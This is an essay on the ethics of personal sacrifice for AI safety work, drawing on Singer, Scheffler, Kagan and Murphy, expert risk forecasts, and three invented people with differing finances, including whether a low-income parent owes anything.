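# How much to sacrifice for AI safety, and what is owed by people with little money to spare

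## What is asked of people and what it can cost them

AI safety work is any effort meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including research, policy, campaigning, donations, and support roles such as bookkeeping. Someone who comes to believe that AI may cause a catastrophe has to decide how much money, income, security, health or liberty to give up to help prevent it.

Philosophers have argued for decades about what well-off people owe to strangers in need. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has added much practical advice on careers and giving. Both are relevant to how much to sacrifice for AI safety, but much of the philosophy concerns famine and poverty, where the harm is already visible and a donor can know roughly what a dollar buys. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and nobody can say with confidence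 how much a year of someone's work changes its likelihood.

### The kinds of cost

People can pay for AI safety work in at least seven ways.

- Donations: a person who takes home $50,000 and gives away a tenth of it has $5,000 a year less to live on.
- Forgone pay: Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a former senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, left after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Whatever those offers would have paid is income he gave up.
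- Job security: someone leaves a permanent post for a research grant that runs out after twelve months.
- Time: Raemon (2018), in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, passed on advice from Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, that people with enough savings should quit their jobs and study AI full-time. Learning what they needed might take six months to two years.
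- Health: in the same post Raemon described an earlier period of treating the world as an emergency and becoming "increasingly miserable for 3 years".
- Relationships: a researcher moves across the country for a job, and a partner who can't move stays behind.
- Liberty: a protester who blocks the entrance to an AI company's office risks arrest, and possibly jail.

Some of these harms are easier to recover from than others. People can rebuild their savings over a few years of ordinary work, but a criminal record or a breakdown may affect them for much longer. Some of the harms also affect people who never agreed to them, most obviously children.

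### Obligation, excuse and room to spare

An obligation is something a person would be wrong not to do, unless they have an excuse. A supererogatory act, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, is morally good but not required. An excuse is a fact about someone's circumstances, such as illness, a threat or an honest mistake, that removes the blame for failing to meet an obligation.

Being excused from an obligation is different from never having had it. A nurse who is too ill to work a shift was still due to work it and should probably ring the ward, while a nurse with the day off owes the ward nothing. In the same way, if poverty excuses someone from contributing, they may have something to make up when their income rises, but if poverty means the duty never arose, they have nothing to make up.

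People who urge others to act on AI risk don't always claim that anyone is obliged to. Raemon wanted readers to rearrange their lives around AI risk and called this the obviously right thing to do for someone like him, but wrote, "I still don't see any of this as an obligation". These views are consistent, because a person can think an act is their best option without thinking it would be wrong to refuse.

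Financial slack is the money, time and security left over after a person's needs and existing duties are met. Runway is the number of months a person could live without earning, which is roughly savings divided by monthly spending. A well-paid person with no savings may have plenty of slack every month but almost no runway. Someone who has just lost a job after years of careful saving is in the opposite position.

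### How large the risk is, and how soon

The stakes could be high because several companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people, and nobody has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If a system pursued other aims, people might lose control of it for good. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists much higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI (about 50%, with no date attached), and Marcus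 Williams of OpenAI (a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown). At the low end, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow.

Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its 2% is the median expert's forecast for 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. The forecast rises to 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The forecasts for 2030 are far lower, at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

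AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked them about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which people could survive. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published these figures in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the events that alarmed people this year.

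Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are higher when less harm counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, a method in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. This is some reason to think that safety efforts can help, though the experts were judging mitigation as a whole, not one person's contribution.

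AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues to take its survey. About one in ten replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented. Hubinger and Irving may be examples of the reverse problem, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. Both findings can be true, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about deepfakes.

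The disagreement about dates is just as wide. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company will probably have AI systems so good at research that it would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team working without AI. This milestone is narrower than AGI, so the two forecasts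 differ by less than the dates suggest, though still by a lot.

The wording of a question can by itself move such dates by decades. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098, and AI Impacts could not explain why the gap was so large.

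*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. They do have one on nearer-term progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, were further off, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to move the 2050 date somewhat earlier. They are only an indirect reason to expect a catastrophe, though they make the rapid scenario more plausible and so give more weight to the experts' 10% figure relative to their 2%.

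Someone deciding what to give up doesn't have to settle on one probability of an AI catastrophe, and probably can't. They can work through the decision at 2%, 10% and 50% and see whether the answer changes. When they expect advanced AI to arrive may change it more. A person who expects AGI around 2050 can train or save for five years first, but someone who expects fully automated AI research in 2027 would finish that plan after the period that worried them most.

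### Three invented people

An engineer, a parent and a graduate, all three invented, will serve as test cases throughout, and their figures stay fixed.

The engineer takes home $200,000 a year, spends $90,000 and has $900,000 saved. The parent has one child, takes home $44,000 and spends $42,000, of which $38,000 is essential, and has $14,000 saved. The graduate has $6,000 saved and spends $1,500 a month, or $500 when living with family.

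| Invented person | Monthly spending | Savings | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $7,500 | $900,000 | 120 months |
| Parent | $3,500 | $14,000 | 4 months |
| Graduate, living alone | $1,500 | $6,000 | 4 months |
| Graduate, living with family | $500 | $6,000 | 12 months |

The parent and the graduate living alone each have enough savings to last four months. The graduate could make the money last three times as long by moving home, if the family is willing and able to cover the difference. The parent has no comparable option, and cutting spending to essentials would stretch the savings only to about four and a half months.

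Percentages are a misleading way to compare sacrifices between people with such different finances. A tenth of the engineer's take-home pay is $20,000, which comes out of the $110,000 left over each year. A tenth of the parent's is $4,400, but the parent has only $2,000 left over. The other $2,400 would have to come from savings or from the $4,000 a year the parent spends on non-essentials, which for a family with a child could mean birthdays and school trips.

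Comparing sacrifices in raw dollars is misleading too. Suppose the engineer takes a year off without pay to study AI safety. Savings fall from $900,000 to $810,000, when a year of normal work would have raised them to $1,010,000, so the year costs $200,000. (The $90,000 of living expenses isn't an extra cost, because the engineer would have spent it anyway.) The parent's year off costs only $44,000 in lost pay, but the parent's savings run out after four months, and the remaining eight need another $28,000 that the parent doesn't have. The engineer gives up more than four times as much money and is still rich at the end of the year, while the parent would be in debt or behind on the rent soon after the savings ran out.

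### The order of the decision

The first question is what morality can require of anyone for the sake of AI safety, because the answer can settle later questions or change what they mean. If morality requires nothing, people can decide according to what they want, and nobody has grounds to blame the engineer for staying. If it can require something, the next question is how a person's means change what it requires, and the answer may differ for the engineer and the parent.

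Both of them would then need to estimate what their effort would achieve, since it is hard to demand a sacrifice that changes nothing, however large the danger. Often they will find that the attempt would probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how much money a person has saved, and the question is hardest for jail, hunger strikes and public resignations, where a person risks the most. Before starting, a person should also think about when to stop, while they still have savings and health to protect.

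## How much sacrifice morality can require

The best-known argument that comfortable people must make large sacrifices for strangers is Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which is about refugees. When Singer wrote it in November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and governments and private donors had so far given about £65 million.

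### Singer's argument

Singer's reasoning comes down to three premises.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and much of what they would give up isn't of comparable importance.

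It follows that they ought to give, and that keeping the money is wrong rather than merely ungenerous. Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Singer supports it with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death.

The second premise is the strong version of Singer's principle. It requires donors to keep giving until another gift would cause their own households as much suffering as it relieved elsewhere, which would leave them almost as poor as the refugees. The moderate version requires people to prevent something very bad only if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version, but he offered the moderate one to show that even a weaker principle would rule out much of what people in rich countries buy. In a later postscript, he called the moderate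 version too weak because people can escape it by deciding that fashionable clothes are morally significant.

Under the moderate version, the engineer would give up whatever they sincerely regard as unimportant. That would include some of the $90,000 they spend each year and probably most of the $110,000 they save, since they already hold ten years' living expenses. The strong version would also require giving up most of that $900,000 and many of their remaining comforts. The engineer could keep enough to stay healthy and hold the job, because Singer accepts that worn-out people achieve less. Apart from that limit, he concludes that people ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering.

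### From the pond to AI safety

AI safety work differs from the passer-by's rescue in three ways. The passer-by can see the child, can be nearly sure of saving it, and may be the only person there.

Singer gives a Bengali whose name he will never know the same weight as a neighbour's child, so it would make no difference to him that AI's potential victims cannot be identified. A more important difference is that the Bengali refugees he wrote about were already dying, whereas AI may never endanger anyone in this way. That makes the harm less certain, but it does not justify caring less about the people it would kill.

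Uncertainty about what one person can achieve is a bigger problem for the argument. Singer's principle covers bad things we have the power to prevent, and he adds in the postscript that nobody is obliged to give aid unless it is likely to be effective. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a year of unpaid work by the engineer would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Read literally, Singer's condition isn't met, because the year's work will almost certainly make no difference. But about eight billion people are alive, so on average the work saves eight lives for $200,000, or $25,000 each. Each bednet against malaria also has only a small chance of saving a life, but a donor who buys enough nets can be almost sure of saving someone. The engineer can't spread the risk in that way, because human extinction is a single event.

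People can have a duty to act even when they are unlikely to prevent any harm. An aircraft mechanic who skips a safety check acts wrongly, even if the check prevents only one crash in a million flights. But the mechanic has taken on responsibility for the passengers, and the engineer has taken on no such responsibility for humanity. Singer's principle extends to AI safety only if bystanders must also weigh small chances of preventing harm, roughly in proportion to their size. Many people would accept that requirement for a one-in-ten chance but reject it for a one-in-a-billion chance.

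Singer discusses an argument that each person owes little because millions of others could help too. According to this argument, if everyone in his circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough. He has no reason to give more than anyone else in the same circumstances, so he needn't give more than £5. Singer replies that this shows only what he would owe if everyone else gave £5, and they won't. He accepts that his obligation shrinks when he can expect others to contribute, because less remains to be done. On this view, the engineer's duty to support AI safety depends on how much money and work other people will actually supply.

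Even someone who accepts all of this might owe nothing to AI safety in particular. Singer wanted people to support whatever aid is most effective, so an engineer who thinks bednets do more good per dollar should buy bednets.

### Integrity and the personal prerogative

Bernard Williams criticised utilitarianism, the view that people ought always to produce the most wellbeing overall, for what it does to a person's deepest commitments. In a passage quoted in Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994), Williams objected that utilitarianism makes a man "into a channel between the input of everyone's projects, including his own" and the best available decision. One of Williams's examples is George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job in a weapons laboratory. If George refuses, a keener chemist will take the post, so the utilitarian sum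 favours accepting. An AI version would be an engineer who thinks nobody should build superhuman AI, but learns that they could do the most good by joining a company that is building it. Even if the salary were excellent, the engineer would be making a large sacrifice.

Scheffler pointed out that nearly every moral view tells people to drop their projects if things elsewhere get bad enough. Human extinction is surely bad enough, so an appeal to integrity can't by itself show how much the engineer may refuse to do. Scheffler thought the real fault was requiring people to give their own lives attention in strict proportion to the impartial value of doing so. To remedy this, he proposed a personal prerogative in a book first published in 1982. It permits people to give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial view would.

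Shelly Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restated the prerogative as a simple comparison. A person may decline to help if

G ≤ M × C

where G is the good that others lose, C is the cost that the person avoids, and M is the number of times more heavily people may count their own interests. With M at 1, everyone's interests count equally, as they do for a utilitarian. With M at infinity, nobody ever has to help anyone. At any value in between, a person may still choose to make the sacrifice, and the sacrifice is then supererogatory.

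Neither philosopher puts a number on M, but one of Kagan's examples suggests a minimum. He wrote that most people believe they needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), uses the same figure. $10,000 is a thousandth of that value, so M has to be at least 1,000 to fit that belief.

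The engineer's unpaid year costs $200,000, equivalent to a fiftieth of a life at the same rate. With M at 1,000, the engineer may decline if the year would save 20 lives or fewer on average. If the year reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight, so the engineer may stay in the job. If it reduced the chance by one in 100 million, it would save 80, so the engineer must leave. The conversion is crude and probably overstates the loss, since $200,000 matters less to someone with $900,000 than to most people.

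Kagan also used the $10,000 example to argue that the rule permits harm. The rule depends on the size of the losses, not on who causes them, so an M that excuses people from paying $10,000 to save a stranger would also allow them to kill a rich uncle for a $10,000 inheritance. Scheffler couldn't add a ban on doing harm, because he rejected such bans. Under this rule, an engineer at an AI company who ignores safety work is in the same position as one who makes AI systems more dangerous for a high salary, if others lose equally. Anyone who thinks that causing the danger is worse needs a separate rule against it.

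### When the stakes are vast

The prerogative allows the engineer to decline only while the stakes are moderate. The table keeps M at 1,000 and shows the smallest reduction in the chance of extinction that would oblige the engineer to act. It first counts the eight billion people alive now, then eight trillion present and future people, which is an invented figure.

| Sacrifice | Lives it must save on average | Reduction needed, 8 billion people | Reduction needed, 8 trillion people |
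|---|---|---|---|
| A year without pay | More than 20 | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 400 billion |
| The engineer's own life | More than 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 billion |

If future people count, the engineer would have to die for a reduction of little more than one in eight billion. Raising M doesn't solve this, because for any fixed M, a large enough population makes any sacrifice obligatory at any given odds. For example, setting M at a million returns the last figure in the table to one in eight million, but assuming a thousand times as many future people undoes the change.

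The rule has a related weakness when someone applies it repeatedly. Suppose the engineer takes the unpaid year and the same opportunity comes up again. A second or third year would cost about as much as the first and do about as much good, so the comparison would give the same result each time.

Garrett Cullity argued in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) that people should add up their sacrifices over a lifetime instead of judging each new one as if it were the first. On his view, someone who has already given a great deal may refuse a further small sacrifice, even one that would help others much more than it would hurt the giver. He reasoned that we help strangers partly so that they can have friendships, absorbing projects and the other things that make a life go well. It would be odd to have a duty to provide these things if it were wrong for anybody to have them while others were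 in need. He concluded that people may live lives that include them, but may not spend freely on luxuries that add little. A critic can answer that a stranger's life is worth saving even if the stranger ought to be living differently.

Counting sacrifice over a lifetime allows a cap on the total that morality can require. The engineer might owe two years' income over a career, for example, and would owe no more even if a thousand times as many people turned out to be at risk. Scheffler left open, in a footnote, whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however high the stakes. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposed a prerogative in which the required sacrifice isn't proportional to the good at stake. Such a rule limits the demand only if the required sacrifice eventually levels off. If it keeps rising, however slowly, a large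 enough catastrophe will still require everything the engineer has.

As long as small chances count in full, then, only a cap limits what the engineer owes. But a cap would allow someone who had reached it to refuse to press a button that would certainly save everyone, because they would lose a finger by pressing it. Hardly anyone would accept that refusal. AI safety workers almost never face such a choice, though, and a cap is much easier to believe in when the next sacrifice has one chance in a billion of mattering. Some people avoid the problem by ignoring minute chances altogether, which is a view more about gambles than about sacrifice.

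### A fair share of the cost

Liam Murphy, a legal and moral philosopher, set a different kind of limit. He thinks people need give no more than a fair share, the amount they would have to contribute if everyone able to help did their part. When others refuse, Singer thinks the rest must do more, while Murphy thinks it unfair to require this. Critics usually object by imagining two children drowning in the pond and two adults beside it. One adult walks away, and the other saves one child, which is a fair share, and leaves the second to drown. Most people find that appalling. They are less appalled when a donor stops at a fair share of famine relief or AI safety, though Singer would attribute the difference to psychology.

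A person's fair share of AI safety depends on how much everyone together ought to spend. Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, that is $5,000 a year, and Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. For the engineer, 5% of take-home pay is $10,000 a year.

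That is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and removing half of it would justify spending half as much. Jones also built a model that allows for imperfect spending, but its much higher figures are hard to reconcile with his simple calculation. In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With GDP at $85,000 per person, that costs about $134,000 each, while a cut of a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count ten years of payments as one, which would inflate its results. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. Gilson (2026), interviewing him for Stanford's business school, reported that the best amount averaged about 8% of GDP, though this figure may be inflated for the same reason.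 In about a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

So 5% is better read as a ceiling for a purely selfish population facing a 1% risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. That risk includes permanent loss of human power as well as extinction. If all of it were a risk of death, the same calculation would give $25,000 per person per year at 5% and $50,000 at 10%, and $50,000 is well over half of GDP per person.

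A fair share also can't exceed what people could usefully spend. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimated the cost of measures the US government could take against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The total was less than $400 billion over ten years, or about $1,200 per American. Up to $10 billion of that was for AI safety and governance, or about $30 per American over the decade. Even if the engineer paid ten times the average, that would be $300 in total, compared with $100,000 for ten years of giving 5%. Their AI figure may well be too low, but the gap is so wide because Jones estimated what safety would be worth, while Shulman and Thornley added up the prices of measures people already knew how to carry out.

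### Paying alone

Jones's calculation assumes no altruism, but it gives a selfish person almost no reason to donate. Suppose 330 million Americans each paid $100,000 and the 1% risk disappeared. Each would get $100,000 worth of extra safety and break even. If only the engineer paid, and each dollar did as much good as before, the risk would fall by one 330-millionth of 1%, which is worth about three hundredths of a cent to the engineer. If the first dollars were a thousand times more effective than average, the engineer would get back about 30 cents.

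A selfish engineer should therefore vote for a tax that everyone must pay but give nothing voluntarily. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about countries. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a similar position, since each can reason that slowing down alone would change little.

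The calculation changes for someone who cares about other people. The engineer's $100,000 buys $100,000 worth of safety when the tiny gains to every American are added together, and about $2.4 million worth if the rest of the world counts equally. The reason to pay alone is therefore altruistic, and its strength depends on the same questions about weights and caps as before. On Murphy's view, the engineer owes $10,000 a year (if 5% is right) whether or not anyone else pays. Part of the duty might be to campaign for the tax. Singer said he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning more important than giving, though he doubted that people who didn't give would be persuasive.

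Murphy's limit depends on everyone's share being modest, which may not be the case. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, draws on work by Andreas Mogensen to argue that once the long-term future counts, people alive today could owe very large sacrifices even if everyone helped. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, the benefit triples. A 5% share of income then becomes 15%, or $30,000 a year for the engineer. Ten such generations would push the share past 100%, so if future people count fully, a fair share needs a cap as well.

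### Whether high demands count against a moral view

All these limits rest on the demandingness objection, the argument that a moral view is mistaken because it requires too much sacrifice. Kagan thought philosophers accepted this objection without adequately defending it. Defenders of limits must explain why people may refuse to make a large sacrifice, why they may also choose to make it, and why they must still help when helping requires little sacrifice. Kagan found that each existing explanation failed on at least one of these points. Thomas Nagel had argued that people's reasons to pursue their own projects can outweigh their reasons to promote the general good. Kagan replied that, if so, it is hard to see why people may still make the sacrifice, since they would be acting against the stronger reasons. David Heyd had argued that nobody can compare the strength of the two kinds of reason,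 but this makes it hard to see why anyone would ever have to help, even when helping requires almost no sacrifice.

Scheffler defended the prerogative by arguing that people naturally care about their projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value, and that a moral view should reflect this. Kagan answered that people's failure to act impartially doesn't show that they aren't required to. He concluded only that if nobody can defend the intuition that morality's demands have limits, the intuition may be mistaken. He didn't claim to have proved that morality is extremely demanding. His argument should make the engineer less confident in any particular value of M. But the engineer needn't act as though M were 1, since Singer's strong principle also rests on intuitions, including the one about the pond.

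*The Demandingness Objection* collects several replies from utilitarians. Some soften the demand by arguing that the best plan leaves room for rest and ordinary pleasures, because people burn out and extreme self-denial puts others off joining. Others rank actions from better to worse instead of treating anything less than the best as wrong. They consider giving 10% better than giving 1%, and they praise people for moving in the right direction. An engineer who thinks like this has no threshold to meet but always has reason to do more. Still others accept that morality is very demanding, and point out that most people already think so in wartime, when a country may ask its citizens for their property or their lives.

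David Sobel, quoted in the same chapter, replies with a case in which Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Critics say that requiring Joe to give up a kidney asks too much of him. But nobody says that letting him keep it asks too much of Sally, who would die. Sobel concludes that the objection works only for people who already think that the losses a moral view requires matter more than the losses it allows.

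His argument loses much of its force when applied to AI safety. Sally has far more to lose than Joe, but no individual has nearly as much to lose from the engineer's choice as the engineer does. If the engineer's unpaid year would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, then each person on Earth loses a one-in-a-billion chance of survival when the engineer stays in the job. At $10 million a life, that chance is worth one cent to each of them, while the engineer would be giving up $200,000. The case for quitting depends on adding up eight billion one-cent losses to get $80 million. Utilitarians think that adding them up is plainly right. People who think morality is about what individuals can reasonably ask of one another often reject it, and in their view the engineer may stay even though the total is 400 times what the engineer would give up.

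The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to the objection by comparing moral demands with other unwelcome facts. The annoyance of turning round after driving a hundred miles doesn't show that the direction was right, and the expense of treatment to save a person's legs doesn't show that losing them wouldn't be so bad. Carlsmith grants that moral obligations could have a built-in limit if they resemble taxes, which people agree on for mutual benefit and won't pay if the rate is too high. But the more a person sees preventing a catastrophe as something they care about, the less reason they have to expect the sacrifice to be small.

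On this approach, the engineer would picture what they would give up in an unpaid year and what it might prevent, and ask whether the exchange is worth it. They could decide that it is without being obliged to make it, much as Raemon thought reorganising his life around AI risk was right but not a duty. Carlsmith also worries that some people use arguments like his to bully themselves. He thinks people's reluctance to make extreme sacrifices often reflects good sense that they can't easily put into words, especially when the act is irreversible and its effects are poorly understood. His approach has little to offer an engineer who looks clearly at the danger and doesn't care much about it, whereas Singer and Murphy would both say such a person still owes something.

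### A tenth of income

MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, proposed a principle meant to avoid the demandingness objection. Their "very weak principle of sacrifice" holds that morality requires most middle-class people in rich countries to spend a tenth or more of what they earn on effective ways of helping others. The objection applies only when a principle requires too much sacrifice, and they think a tenth of a middle-class income isn't too much, so in their view the objection has no force at all against this principle. A flat tenth is much harder on people with little wealth, though the word "most" leaves room for exceptions.

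The engineer's case is easy, because the $20,000 would come out of money that would otherwise be saved. But answering one objection doesn't establish the principle. Someone who believes that people owe strangers nothing they haven't promised will reject 10% as firmly as 50%. The principle also sets only a minimum, so it doesn't settle whether the engineer owes more. *Morality Is Still Demanding*, a short forum post, criticises effective altruists who call further giving good but not required without explaining why, when the main attraction of that view is that it avoids the objection.

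A pledge creates a new commitment, unlike a principle about what people already owe. MacAskill and Ord helped to found Giving What We Can, which invites people to promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. Even someone who thinks the donation goes beyond duty has a reason to keep giving after making the promise. Scheffler suggested that people who make promises ordinarily lose the prerogative to put their own interests first where the promise applies, so an engineer who has pledged couldn't stop giving merely to buy a bigger house.

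The obligation to give a tenth also holds under the prerogative, though the original argument for it didn't need that test. With M at 1,000 and a life valued at $10 million, the engineer may refuse only if a donation costs $10,000 or more for each life it saves. Common estimates for the best global health charities are around $5,000, so the engineer has to give. At the invented one-in-a-billion rate, AI safety work costs $25,000 per life, so the engineer may refuse to fund it. If the true effect were three times as large, the cost would fall to about $8,300 and the engineer could no longer refuse. The obligation to give a substantial sum to something effective is therefore much firmer than any obligation to spend it on AI safety or to leave the job, both of which depend on a probability that could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

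## Whether people with little money to spare are obliged to contribute

The parent takes home $44,000 a year and has $2,000 left after paying for a household of two. People disagree about what someone in this position owes, and they can easily confuse four different claims.

- The parent has no duty to contribute.
- The parent has the same duty as anyone else, but lack of money excuses them from blame for not meeting it.
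- The parent has a smaller duty than the engineer, as a share of income as well as in dollars.
- The parent has the same proportional duty, so if the engineer owes a tenth of income, the parent does too.

### What the parent is able to give

The usual argument that the parent has no duty starts from the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The principle works well against a duty to make the largest sacrifices. A year off without pay would leave the parent $28,000 short once the savings ran out, and if nobody will lend or give them the money, they can't take the year off and keep the home.

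This argument works less well against a duty to donate. The parent has $14,000 in the bank and could give away $4,400 tomorrow, but they couldn't give that much every year and still save and spend as they do now.

A better argument is that the parent already owes the money to their child. Parents owe their own children things that they don't owe to strangers, and on almost any view the rent, the food and the doctor's bill come first. This duty covers the $38,000 of essential spending. Some of the remaining $6,000 should probably go into savings, since the child will suffer too if the parent loses the job. But the duty is unlikely to cover all of the $6,000, because a parent may spend some of it on things that aren't for the child, such as a $150 concert ticket.

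1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and Absolute Poverty* (2021) discusses a similar conflict, in which someone could pay a friend's American medical bills or use the same money to help more people in a poor country. It suggests that Singer might tell them to do both. The engineer, who has $110,000 left over each year, could often do that, but the parent would run out of money after the first $2,000.

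The best case for a duty with an excuse comes from Singer's distinction between what people ought to do and what others should blame them for. In his book The Life You Can Save, published by his organisation of the same name (2022), Singer argues that public praise and blame should depend on what we can reasonably expect of most people. On his strict principle, the parent should probably give up the concert ticket, because lives matter more. But few parents on $44,000 give much, so nobody should blame this one for giving little. Singer adds that people can't use this reasoning on themselves, because the fact that most people wouldn't do something is no reason for any one person not to do it. So the excuse gives others a reason not to criticise the parent, but it doesn't help the parent decide what to do.

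The excuse view also implies that the parent, who has the duty and is only excused from it, may have to make up later for what they didn't give. After ten years of not giving $4,400 a year, they would owe $44,000 when they got a better job. Most people would say that the parent owes just the normal amount from then on, which suggests that there was no unmet duty in the meantime. Excuses fit other cases better, such as someone who had money to spare but was too depressed to open their post.

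### Rich by world standards

People in rich countries who feel poor are often much better off than most of the world. Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality* puts the world's median income in 2026 at a little under $10 a day, adjusted for lower prices in poor countries. According to Giving What We Can's *What should I think about before taking a pledge*, someone with $30,000 a year after tax is in the richest 4.7% of the world. IAI's *The moral price tag of decency*, an essay by the philosopher Michael Plant, places a worker on median UK pay of about £37,000 in the top 2%. Plant thinks people in this position suffer from "money dysmorphia", seeing themselves as poorer than they are because they compare themselves with richer neighbours.

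The parent earns well over $30,000, but has a child to support. Our World in Data's figures divide a household's income equally among its members, children included, so the parent and child each count as having $60 a day. US prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so that $60 is worth about $50 in the 2021 dollars the figures use. A person needs about $55 a day to be in the world's richest tenth, so the parent is just outside it.

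Dividing by two probably understates the parent's standard of living, since a parent and child share a kitchen and a heating bill. The Luxembourg Income Study, another database that Our World in Data describes, divides by the square root of the household's size instead. By that method, the parent lives about as well as a single person on $31,000, though a proper ranking would adjust everyone else's household in the same way. Giving What We Can's *How Rich Am I Methodology* describes all such rankings as best guesses. By any of these methods, the parent has around five times the world's median income or more.

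That is a good reply to someone who says they are too poor to help people living on $3 a day. The Life You Can Save's *The Moral Imperative for Giving* goes further and claims that most people in affluent countries, even those who aren't affluent by local standards, could help without greatly reducing their quality of life. But a high world rank doesn't give the parent any more money to spend. Adjusting for prices doesn't change this if the parent has to buy things that a poorer family elsewhere can do without, such as a car to get to work.

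The reply is also weaker when the money is for AI safety. A donation to famine relief moves money from someone richer to someone poorer, which is a large part of why the donor's rank matters. A donation to AI safety may pay the salary of a researcher who earns three times what the parent does, and whose work is meant to protect everyone, including the engineer. An impartial donor would care only about how much the research lowers the risk, but anyone who cares about fairness will wonder why the parent should pay before the engineer has.

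### Aloyo's case against a flat tenth

Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, accepts that most well-off people should give more, but argues that giving a tenth is the wrong rule. He is responding to MacAskill and colleagues, whose principle covers most of the top half of earners in rich countries. They exempt people with unusually high living costs, and their only example is a disability that requires a lot of healthcare.

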